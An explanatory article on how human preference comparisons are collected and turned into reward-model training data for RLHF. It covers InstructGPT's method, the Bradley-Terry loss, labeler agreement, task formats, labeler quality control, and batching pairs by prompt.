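# Ranking-based human preference data for reward models: labeler agreement, accuracy limits and cost

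## What preference data is and how a reward model learns from it

Preference data records human judgments about which of several responses to the same request is better. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models in which people's choices define what counts as a good answer. Labelers, who are paid to make these choices, cannot judge every response a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on the labelers' choices. The reward model takes a request and a response and gives the response a single score, which is then used to train the language model.

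Some tasks don't need preference data, because a program can check whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which of two poems is better. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI similarly said it used RLHF because the problems it wanted to solve were complex and subjective, and simple automatic metrics did not fully capture them.

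### One prompt through the three steps

That page announced InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made from its earlier model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step method in detail.

A prompt is the text that a user gives to a model. In one of OpenAI's examples, the prompt was "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 responded with more requests of the same kind, beginning with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next word of internet text, where a request like this could plausibly be followed by a list of similar ones. *Instructions and Alignment* (O'Connor, 2025) reproduces a textbook passage that explains the response in the same way, saying that the model continues the text without acting on the intent behind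 it.

In the first step, a labeler writes a demonstration, which is a good answer to a prompt. For the moon prompt, that might be three short sentences about astronauts who flew to the moon, walked around and came home. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and collected demonstrations for roughly 13,000 training prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the labelers themselves. They then trained GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations, a process called supervised fine-tuning. The result is the first version of the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model that produces the responses and is being trained.

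The second step produces the preference data. The policy picks its words partly at random, so it can generate several different answers to the same prompt. Suppose it gives four answers about the moon landing. The first tells the story simply and correctly. The second is also correct, but it is full of words like "trajectory" that a six-year-old wouldn't understand. The third explains what the moon is but leaves out the landing, and in the fourth, the astronauts land on Mars. A labeler ranks the four from best to worst. A comparison is a judgment about which of two responses to the same prompt is better, so a ranking of four responses contains six comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 training prompts in this step and showed labelers between four and nine responses at a time.

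A comparison only shows how responses rank relative to each other. The answer about what the moon is ranks above the answer about Mars, though neither does what the user asked. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert points out that a model can learn from a comparison even when every response in it is wrong.

Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on the comparisons. They started with the model from the first step, removed the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into word probabilities, and had the network output one number instead. Their reward models had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, both to save computing power and because training the larger size could be unstable.

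In the third step the labelers drop out. The policy receives a prompt from another set, of about 31,000, and writes a response; the reward model scores it; and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The policy does not train on the bare score, however. Leaving aside an optional term that mixes in GPT-3's original training text, it trains on

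$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the current policy and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ the policy as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The second term is a penalty for drifting. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the supervised model to give a certain response, the logarithm is 2.3, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty takes 0.23 off the score. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, who used the same device earlier, wanted it partly to keep the policy within the range of text where the reward model's scores are valid. A reward model has learned from a limited sample of responses, and its scores for text unlike that sample may mean little.

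A reward model is useful because it can score many more responses than people label. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policies on 2 million scored responses but used at most 60,000 human labels per task. Developers can also collect new comparisons of the improved policy's responses and retrain the reward model. When Ziegler and colleagues did this for summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the resulting policy to one trained without new comparisons 71% of the time. The new comparisons made no difference on simpler style tasks.

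After this training, InstructGPT's answer to the moon prompt begins "People went to the moon". Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

### From choices to scores

A labeler supplies only an order, and the reward model has to output a number. The link between the two is an assumption about how people choose, the Bradley-Terry model. In its original form each item has a positive strength $p$, and a judge prefers A to B with probability $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. An item of strength 3 thus beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ allows the score $r$ to be any number, positive or negative, which suits a neural network. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r(A)}$ then gives

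$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}} = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In words, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a labeler will prefer the first response to the second.

Training looks for the scores that make the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible. For one comparison, in which the labeler preferred $y_w$ (the winner) to $y_l$ (the loser), the quantity to minimize is the pairwise loss

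$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here is what the formula gives for a few score gaps:

| Score of A minus score of B | Probability that a labeler prefers A | Loss if the labeler chose A | Loss if the labeler chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Say the reward model scores the simple moon story 1.5 and the one with "trajectory" 0.5. The gap is 1, so the model gives the simple story a 73% chance of winning. If the labeler did choose it, the loss is small and training widens the gap a little. If the labeler chose the other one, the loss is four times as large, and training pulls the scores together with more force. (The pull on the gap equals the probability that the model had given to the choice the labeler did not make: 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.)

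If 100 labelers judge the same pair and 73 choose A, those 73 choices widen the gap during training and the other 27 narrow it, until the two effects balance at a gap of log(73/27), or about 1. The loss therefore moves the model's prediction towards the share of people who chose each response, rather than towards certainty. In practice the data rarely shows that share directly, since Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each to save money. The model has to estimate which pairs are close calls from the labels on similar pairs.

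The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss. The added amount could even vary from prompt to prompt, because each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt. Comparisons alone therefore give no reason to think that a poem with a score of 2 is better than a piece of tax advice with a score of 1. Since the zero point is arbitrary, developers choose one. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0. Doubling every score, however, keeps the order of the responses but raises a predicted probability of 73% to 88%.

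In *Lecture 2* of the same course, Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model a useful approximation. The model assumes that one score per response is enough to represent people's preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices, and Lambert notes that human preferences on complex questions can be circular in this way. Preferences also shift over time and with the wording of the question.

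Reward models are usually judged by their accuracy, which is the share of comparisons not used in training where the model scores the human-preferred response higher. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labelers in those four groups with 72.4% accuracy and the choices of the fifth group with 69.6%, so most of what they had learned carried over to labelers whose data was not used in training.

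Accuracy measures only whether a reward model scores the preferred response above the rejected one, so a gap of 0.1 counts as much as a gap of 3. A model can therefore be accurate and still give a badly wrong estimate of how contested a question is. Lambert calls reward model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because it is only an indirect measure of what developers ultimately want, which is a better policy.

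### Where the method came from

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their statistical model in 1952, long before language models, in an article on the method of paired comparisons. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the technique's other roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used human preferences to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari video games. Ziegler and colleagues brought the approach to language models two years later, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. OpenAI applied it to summarization in 2020, then used the same methods to train InstructGPT on a far wider range of requests.

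Ziegler and colleagues asked people to compare responses rather than score each one. In early experiments, they found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for an absolute number, and tests on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Most later work has also used comparisons, although Ziegler and colleagues reported these findings only in a footnote, without figures. In *Preference Data*, Lambert gives another reason for using comparisons: telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

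Ziegler and colleagues got different results for different tasks. For continuing a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, 5,000 comparisons were enough to produce text that people preferred to the untuned model's 86% of the time. For summaries, 60,000 comparisons produced models that mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The researchers suspected that some labelers had checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, in which case the reward model would also have learned to reward copying.

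### What human comparisons are for now

In 2022, human labelers ranked the responses used to train the reward model. As of 2026, developers use human comparisons alongside labels from other models and, for some tasks, automatic checks. Lambert explains that in mathematics, developers can build a preference pair from a correct solution and an incorrect one. If a prompt requires every sentence to start with the letter g, a few lines of code can check which response complies. Reinforcement learning can also use such a check directly as the reward, without a reward model.

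According to Lambert, the balance of human and AI preference labels in the latest models is not publicly known, and as of 2026 no open model had been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent human preference datasets come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project. Companies still buy comparisons from professional labelers. Lambert says the other main uses of paid human work are writing prompts and working on tasks at the edge of what models can do.

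Human comparisons are also used to evaluate finished models, and selling these evaluations has become a business. Lambert reports that Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers, was earning at a rate of about $100 million a year in 2026, about eight months after it began selling evaluations to companies.

How much preference data a developer should buy depends partly on whether labeler agreement limits a reward model's accuracy and on how much signal the labels provide for the money. Two InstructGPT labelers judging independently chose the same response in about 73% of comparisons, and the reward models were 72.4% accurate. The closeness of these figures doesn't establish the common claim that agreement caps accuracy. (A score gap of 1 also corresponds to 73%, but this is a coincidence.) Preference labels are often called cheap per unit of signal because choosing a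 response takes less work than writing one, but this depends heavily on the unit. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, while a demonstration specifies every word of an answer. Neither fact settles which improves the trained model more for the same money.

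## Designing the labeling task: pairs, best of four, full rankings or scores

The information in a comparison depends on which prompts the labelers saw, which models wrote the responses, how many responses appeared on the screen and what question the labelers answered. OpenAI changed nearly all of these between its three early projects. Ziegler and colleagues had labelers pick the best of four responses. A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers two summaries at a time in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank up to nine responses.

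| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Book excerpts, news articles, Reddit posts | Reddit posts | Requests from customers and labelers |
| Source of responses | Original model or current policy | Human-written summaries and many models | Mostly supervised models |
| Responses shown | 4 | 2 | 4 to 9 |
| Question | Which is best? | Which is better, and how confident are you? (9 points) | Score each from 1 to 7, answer yes/no questions, then rank them all |
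| Labelers | Freelancers managed by Scale AI, a data-labeling company | Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge, trained by the researchers | About 40 people from Upwork and Scale, chosen by a screening test |

### Choosing the prompts

Stiennon and colleagues started with about 3 million Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries, and kept 123,169 of them, all from forums that the general public could understand. They required the writer's summary to be 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so that length would have less influence on the labelers' choices. Length still had some influence, as the trained models learned to write longer summaries within the limit. Adjusting for length lowered the rate at which labelers preferred their summaries to the human-written ones by about 5 percentage points.

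Summarization research more commonly used news articles, but a model could do well on those without learning to summarize, because copying the first few sentences of an article already gives a strong summary. Copying does badly on Reddit posts.

People rarely gave the original GPT-3 plain instructions, so Ouyang and colleagues had labelers write the first prompts for InstructGPT. The labelers wrote arbitrary tasks, instructions with several worked examples, and prompts based on uses that customers had described when applying for access. OpenAI trained an early model on this material and put it online, and customers' prompts to that model became the main source. Of the prompts used to train the reward model, 26,584 came from customers and 6,623 from labelers.

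The team removed prompts that shared a long opening, took no more than about 200 from any one customer, and never split a customer's prompts between training and test data. Without that last rule, a reward model could look accurate because it had been trained on nearly the same request.

If the training prompts rarely include a kind of question, the model may handle it badly. InstructGPT sometimes went along with a false premise in a question, and the researchers suspected this was because few training prompts had contained one. Labelers had instructions to infer the user's intent and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, but they couldn't see where the customer would use the answer.

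*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) studies collecting preference labels from users themselves, which avoids this guesswork. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally shows a user two responses to the same question and asks which is better. Users know what they meant, and they often know more about the subject than a hired labeler would. But they have little reason to choose carefully, and the company can't insert test questions because the users write the prompts.

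### Choosing the models that write the responses

A reward model is most reliable on responses like those it learned from, but the policy's responses change during training. When Ziegler and colleagues collected new comparisons as the policy trained, they kept sending its current responses to labelers and retrained the reward model 19 times.

This kept the data current but made the system harder to run. A bug in any part of it stopped the whole run. By the time Scale identified a careless labeler, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. One bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty for drifting, so the policy learned to write fluent text of the kind labelers liked least. Because the instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon wrote nothing else while the researchers were asleep. They later suggested giving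 every labeler a way to halt training.

They also recommended working in batches, which Stiennon and colleagues then did. Stiennon's team sent labelers a large set of pairs, retrained the reward model on all the labels collected so far, trained new policies against it and used those policies' outputs in part of the next set. The slower pace left time to check the labelers' work.

Stiennon and colleagues say they had no systematic plan for which models to sample from and chose what seemed best at the time. Based on totals calculated from their published counts, about 44% of the roughly 65,000 comparisons included the human-written summary, and about 41% were between two samples from the same model. It is often easy to choose between a human summary and an early model's attempt, but two summaries from the same well-trained policy can be nearly equal in quality, and labelers agreed with the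 researchers least often on such pairs.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested whether reward models learn better from pairs of responses that differ a lot. They measured the similarity of paired responses in public preference datasets by converting each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which come from the same family of models, were much more alike than those in UltraFeedback, a machine-generated dataset. They then trained reward models either on dissimilar pairs only or on a random sample of the same size. The dissimilar pairs often helped a model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to models with a billion or more. For the model sizes that developers use now, this gives little reason to avoid similar pairs. However, the test measured differences in meaning,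 and two responses can say different things and be equally good.

Cai and Li have another reason for drawing the two responses from different models, which is to find out which users are paying attention. Suppose that careful users prefer model A's response to model B's a fraction $\mu$ of the time. A user with attentiveness $\eta$, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care, then chooses A with probability

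$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

If $\mu$ is 0.7, a fully attentive user picks A 70% of the time, a half-attentive one 60% and a random clicker 50%. If both responses came from the same model, $\mu$ would be 0.5 and all three users would pick A half the time, so the company couldn't tell them apart. The company also needs to know $\mu$ in advance, because a careful user ($\eta = 1$) comparing similar models ($\mu = 0.6$) picks A 60% of the time, and so does a careless user ($\eta = 0.2$) comparing very unequal ones ($\mu = 1$). Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few dozen examples to estimate $\mu$.

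The method needs a fair amount of data from each user, because even after 25 choices, chance alone moves a user's rate by about 10 points in either direction, which is half the distance between full attention and none. In its simplest form, the method assumes that $\mu$ is the same for everyone, so a careful user who prefers model B's style would look careless.

### How many responses to show

A labeler has to read the prompt before judging any response, so Ziegler and colleagues showed four responses per prompt to spread that reading over more of them. How much this saves depends on the length of the prompt. With a 300-token Reddit post and 40-token summaries, a labeler reads 190 tokens per summary when comparing two and 115 when comparing four. Half of the InstructGPT reward model's training prompts were no longer than 64 tokens. With a 64-token prompt and 90-token answers, going from two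 answers to four only reduces the reading from 122 tokens per answer to 106.

By this reasoning, long lists suit summarization best. But Stiennon and colleagues used pairs for summaries of long posts, while Ouyang and colleagues used lists of four to nine for InstructGPT's mostly short prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used lists to collect comparisons faster, since a ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons, though these are far from independent.

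Longer lists are harder to rank because the labeler has to keep all the responses in mind and order even the mediocre ones. When most of the responses come from similar models, some will be about equally good, and a strict ranking records differences that the labeler doesn't really see. Labelers who pick only the best response don't have to order the rest, but that order goes unrecorded, and the choice can still be hard. Ziegler and colleagues describe labelers facing four summaries that each had a different fault and having to decide which fault mattered least. Even the researchers picked the same summary only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

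Pairs are simpler, but the order of the responses on the screen can matter. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an NVIDIA dataset (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), labelers preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They may have favored whichever response they read last. However, the second response also got the higher helpfulness score more often, by a similar margin, so stronger models may have written more of the responses shown second. Shuffling the order for each task would separate these explanations. Ziegler and colleagues shuffled it when they evaluated finished models.

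Recent published work mostly uses pairs. HelpSteer2-Preference, ChatGPT's comparison screen and the public votes on Arena all use them. Cai and Li define preference data as a prompt, two responses and a label saying which is better, and don't mention longer lists. Companies may well still use full rankings internally. Shen and colleagues complained in 2024 that technical reports on leading models stress the quality of preference data but give few or no details about it.

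### What to ask

For Reddit summaries, Ziegler and colleagues gave labelers only a few lines of instructions. They described a good summary as useful, accurate on the important points and understandable on its own, and a bad one as including information that wasn't in the post. Stiennon and colleagues wrote a longer list that began with the most important quality, capturing the essence of the post, followed by clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, concision and style. They told labelers that there were no firm rules for trading off these qualities and that they would learn how to do it through practice and feedback.

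One of their examples shows why rules would be hard to write. A woman posted about her anxiety over shopping for a wedding dress without her mother, who had left when she was 14, and about trouble with her bridal party. One summary covered both problems but wrongly said she was having doubts about trying on dresses. The other said only that she expected to cry and offend her mother-in-law, which was accurate but missed most of the post. Four labelers chose the first summary and three chose the second.

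Stiennon and colleagues had labelers read each summary without the post and write down what they thought it meant before comparing two summaries. Someone who has already read the post can fill in whatever a vague summary leaves out. The researchers found that this step brought out ambiguities labelers might otherwise have missed.

In the InstructGPT task, labelers first gave each response an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and answered yes/no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, contained violent content or gave harmful advice. They then ranked the responses. Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on the rankings and used the scores and yes/no answers to help describe what had changed between models. They dropped an earlier question about whether a response was "potentially harmful" because labelers had to speculate too much about how someone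 might use the text.

Labeling instructions can cause unwanted behavior in a model. InstructGPT often hedged, giving several possible answers to a simple question that had one fairly clear answer. The researchers suspected that this came partly from telling labelers to reward responses that admitted uncertainty. They also had labelers put helpfulness to the user first when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The reward model was therefore trained on a somewhat different standard from the one used to judge the finished policy.

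Ziegler and colleagues proposed asking labelers for something other than a choice, such as a description of what is wrong with a summary. Two people who disagree about the worst problem might still each accept that the other has found a real one. Wang and colleagues later collected written reasons for each preference. Reward models trained to write such reasons before choosing scored at most 88.1% on RewardBench, a test with 2,985 comparisons, while the same kind of model trained only to name the better response scored 90.0%. The explanations may still help people check the labels.

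### Ties and strength of preference

Ouyang and colleagues encouraged labelers to mark responses of similar quality as tied, then dropped the tied pairs when training the reward model. The standard pairwise loss requires a winner and a loser, but dropping ties loses some information, because a tie suggests that the two responses should get similar scores.

Wang and colleagues didn't allow ties. Their labelers chose between "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in either direction, or said that neither response was valid. According to the paper, this approach drew on earlier work by Anthropic and Meta's Llama 2 team, and was meant to stop labelers from avoiding a choice and make them look harder at small differences. If many people judge an evenly matched pair, a forced choice loses little information, because their votes will split about evenly. With only one label per pair, the choice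 is closer to random, but the data records it as a real preference.

HelpSteer2-Preference used three to five labelers for nearly every pair, and combining their answers reintroduced ties. The researchers averaged the three most similar answers for each pair and rounded the result. This gave 0, meaning no overall preference, for 22% of the samples, which they left out of training.

Strength ratings can also change how much the reward model learns from each pair. The Llama 2 team introduced a loss that asks for a larger score gap when the preference is stronger:

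$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big)$$

In Wang and colleagues' version, the margin $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Suppose the labeler said "much better" and the reward model scores the winner 1 point above the loser. The ordinary loss is 0.31, but the loss with the margin is 2.13, so training pushes hard to widen the gap. They also tried multiplying the ordinary loss by $m$, which gives 0.94 here. This has the same effect as including the pair three times and doesn't require any particular gap.

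On RewardBench, reward models trained with the ordinary loss and with the margin loss both scored 91.5%, and the model trained with the multiplied loss scored 92.7%. Strength ratings therefore seem to help a little when they multiply the loss. The evidence isn't strong, because the gain was about one point on one benchmark, using one dataset with fewer than 7,000 training pairs.

People also use strength scales differently. On Stiennon and colleagues' 9-point scale, one labeler's "fairly confident" could be another's "very confident". The researchers therefore set a separate threshold for each labeler, above which they expected that person's choices to match the researchers' 80% of the time. They used these thresholds to select reliable labels for choosing between reward models. The training loss used only which summary the labeler preferred, not how confident they were.

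### Ratings against rankings

Comparing responses avoids many of the problems of scoring each one separately, since a strict labeler and a generous one can still agree on which response is better. Scores can also show how much better it is. Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10 but gave them up, mainly because they couldn't tell good labelers from bad ones. Careful labelers often used different parts of the scale, and if most scores were 7 or 8, someone who always answered 7 or 8 could pass the quality checks. Scores also drifted during training as labelers got used to better responses.

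*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether ratings and pairwise choices lead to the same preferences. People rated individual responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose between pairs of the same responses, with "equal" allowed. The ratings were then converted into preferences, so a response rated 5 beat one rated 4. The two methods gave different results for 59.4% of 500 pairs. When GPT-3.5 judged about 42,000 pairs in both formats, the results differed for 58%.

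This sounds as if the formats contradict each other more often than not, but most of the mismatches involved a tie:

| Human ratings and rankings of the same pair | Share of 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% |
| One says equal, the other prefers a response | 45.0% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% |

Ties are common with ratings because there are only seven possible scores, and 40.8% of the pairs came out equal. Even among the pairs where both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

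Some of the disagreement between ratings and rankings is ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also checked how often a fourth labeler matched the majority of three others when all four used the ranking format. Agreement was 62.7%, with half a point given when only one side said "equal". Scored the same way, agreement between ratings and rankings was 63.1%. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, but they suggest that changing the format caused little more disagreement than changing the labeler. The often-quoted 60% is therefore a poor measure of the effect of format alone.

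The same researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Human judges compared these with responses from an older OpenAI model. When the judges chose between pairs, the ranking-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 points over unselected responses, and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When the judges gave ratings, the ranking-trained model gained 4.3 points and the rating-trained one 5. Bansal and colleagues concluded that each evaluation format favors models trained on the same format. But the 0.7-point difference under ratings is very small, so the results are equally consistent with rankings being better when judges choose between pairs and about as good when they give ratings. GPT-3.5 had also supplied nearly twice as many rankings as ratings,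 at four times the cost.

In a later and better-matched test by Wang and colleagues, labelers rated both responses on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities, then stated a preference. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the strength and direction of the preference. That is far closer than in the earlier study, probably in part because the labelers had just given the ratings and because the researchers averaged several people's answers. Comparisons still revealed differences too small for the rating scale. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, labelers preferred one of them overall in 45.5% of cases.

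Ratings and preferences worked about equally well for training reward models. A model trained to predict helpfulness ratings scored 93.0% on RewardBench, against 92.7% for the best model trained only on preferences. Training on ratings first and then on preferences gave 93.7%, which suggests that each format provides information the other lacks. In early experiments, though, converting ratings into preferences worked less well than asking labelers for preferences, so teams that plan to train on preferences have reason to collect them directly.

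### Hiring and training the labelers

Ziegler and colleagues left most of the quality control to Scale. They supplied the short instructions and about 100 examples they had labeled. Scale taught the task to a few trusted labelers, collected questions on which several of them agreed, and mixed these into the freelancers' work as tests. Freelancers who did badly on them lost the work. The test questions used responses from the original model, so they became easier to tell apart from the real questions as the policy changed.

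Labelers preferred the trained models' summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, which seemed too good. The models mostly copied from the source, using whole sentences from it 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. The instructions told labelers to penalize claims that weren't in the source but didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. The researchers judged 26 of 30 of the trained model's Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. Labelers may therefore have judged accuracy by checking for copied sentences, a shortcut that would have been fairly reliable.

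Later results suggest that the labelers were only partly to blame. Stiennon and colleagues trained their own labelers carefully, and these labelers also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. The researchers examined the 20 cases, out of 143, where the preference was strongest. In 13 the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article, so the labelers were right to mark these summaries down. The summaries were highlights from news sites, often written for readers who had seen the headline.

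On Reddit posts, however, Ziegler and colleagues' labelers preferred the first three sentences of a post to the author's own summary 97% of the time, whereas copying did poorly with Stiennon and colleagues' trained labelers. Stiennon and colleagues also filtered their posts, which may account for some of the difference, but poor labeling in the Ziegler study probably explains much of it.

Stiennon and colleagues first did many comparisons themselves, then hired a few labelers and discussed their disagreements before writing the instructions. New labelers went through paid training, where they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It paid by the hour rather than by the comparison, which took away one reason to rush. Labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room,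 at office hours or on video calls.

Most pairs went to a single labeler, but 10% to 20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool, which the researchers used to measure agreement and to show labelers where they differed from others. To check whether the labelers' standards drifted over time, the researchers included comparisons between the same early model and the human-written summaries in most batches. Since neither of these changed, a shift in how often the model won would have meant that the labelers had changed. The rate stayed about constant. This check would miss a bad habit that labelers had from the start, and to catch that, the researchers had to do the task themselves and compare answers.

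InstructGPT covered a much wider range of requests, some of them sensitive, so Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates before hiring. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own answers on each task. Candidates also wrote responses to sensitive prompts, and these responses needed an average score of about 6 out of 7. Finally, candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to judge sensitive speech. OpenAI used this question to build a more diverse team because it couldn't legally hire by demographic group. The cutoffs were loose, and the final selection was partly subjective.

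Choosing labelers who agree with the researchers makes careless work less likely, but it also favors people who share the researchers' tastes. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their own preferences shaped the model, since they wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases. As a check, they hired a second group who hadn't taken the screening test and whose labels weren't used in training. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened labelers did, and agreed with each other slightly more often. But both groups came from the same two suppliers, so the check is little evidence of how people outside that pool would judge the responses.

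## Turning a ranking into training pairs

Developers usually break rankings into pairs before training the reward model. Each of the K responses in a ranking pairs with K−1 others, and this counts every pair twice, so the ranking contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons.

A labeler might rank the four answers about the moon landing, from best to worst, as A (the simple story), B (the one with "trajectory"), C (the one without the landing) and D (the one set on Mars). Partway through training, a reward model might score them 1.5, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0, in that order (invented numbers). It places the best and worst answers correctly but scores C above B.

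| Pair (winner over loser) | Score gap | Loss | Push on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| A over C | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| A over D | 2.5 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| B over C | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| B over D | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| C over D | 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The push for each pair is the probability the model gave to the answer the labeler ranked lower. The average loss is 0.36. B over C, the only pair the model has in the wrong order, accounts for 45% of the total loss, while A over D adds almost nothing because the model already scores A far above D. Adding up the pushes on each answer gives +0.72 for A, +0.54 for B, −0.88 for C and −0.38 for D. C's score moves the most because it has to fall below B's and further below A's.

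### Why shuffled pairs caused overfitting

When Ouyang and colleagues pooled the pairs from all prompts, shuffled them and trained InstructGPT's reward model on each one separately, the model overfit in a single pass through the data. It kept getting better at predicting the comparisons it trained on, but not new ones.

The reward model overfit because it trained on the same responses repeatedly. Each response in a ranking of K appears in K−1 pairs, and shuffling scatters these pairs across the dataset, so the model can update on the same text up to K−1 separate times. That is three times for a ranking of four and eight times for a ranking of nine. Ouyang and colleagues had already found that their reward models tended to overfit when trained on the data for more than one pass. With shuffled pairs, a single pass repeated each response about as often as several passes would have.

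The repeated pairs also add little new information, because a ranking that puts A above B and B above C already implies that A beats C. After a few updates, the model may be able to predict the remaining pairs by recognizing the text of the simple story as a winner, without learning what makes it good.

Ouyang and colleagues solved the problem by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together. The reward model scores each response once, all the pair losses are computed from those scores, and their average is used for a single update. The researchers say this greatly improved accuracy on held-out comparisons, but they give no figures. The model still overfit quickly when trained for several passes over the data.

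The change also saved computing power. By the paper's count, a ranking of nine needs nine forward passes (runs of the network over a text) instead of 36. If each response counts as its own pass, 36 separate pairs would need 72. Calculating the 36 differences between the nine scores takes almost no computation. Each training batch held 64 prompts, and so up to 2,304 comparisons.

Averaging the loss over a prompt's pairs gives every prompt the same weight. If the losses were summed instead, a ranking of nine responses would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

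Other teams have adopted the same fix. *HRLAIF* (2024), which describes training on AI-generated preferences, also reports that shuffled pairs easily led to overfitting, and it keeps each prompt's pairs in one batch. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, covers prompts with too many responses to fit in a batch. The extra responses go into later batches, so no response appears twice, but comparisons between responses in different batches are lost. For example, splitting nine responses into groups of six and three would keep 18 of the 36 comparisons.

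### Counting pairs and counting information

InstructGPT's reward model had 33,207 training prompts. Ranking four responses per prompt would give about 199,000 pairs, and ranking nine would give about 1.2 million. Ouyang and colleagues say only that the number of pairs was "an order of magnitude larger" than the number of prompts. Ranking five responses would fit that description, since it gives ten pairs per prompt. They also dropped ties, which lowers the count.

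These totals make the dataset look larger than it is. There are K! ways to order K responses, so a strict ranking carries at most log₂(K!) bits of information. That is roughly the number of yes/no answers needed to identify one of those orders.

| Responses ranked | Pairs | Possible orders | Maximum bits | Bits per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 4.6 | 0.76 |
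| 5 | 10 | 120 | 6.9 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 21 | 5,040 | 12.3 | 0.59 |
| 9 | 36 | 362,880 | 18.5 | 0.51 |

Four responses form six pairs, and six separate judgments could turn out in 64 ways. Only 24 of these are rankings, and the other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A labeler who puts the responses in order can't produce a cycle, so some of the six results follow from the others. The rankings in the InstructGPT training set would hold at most about 152,000 bits of information if each had four responses and 613,000 if each had nine.

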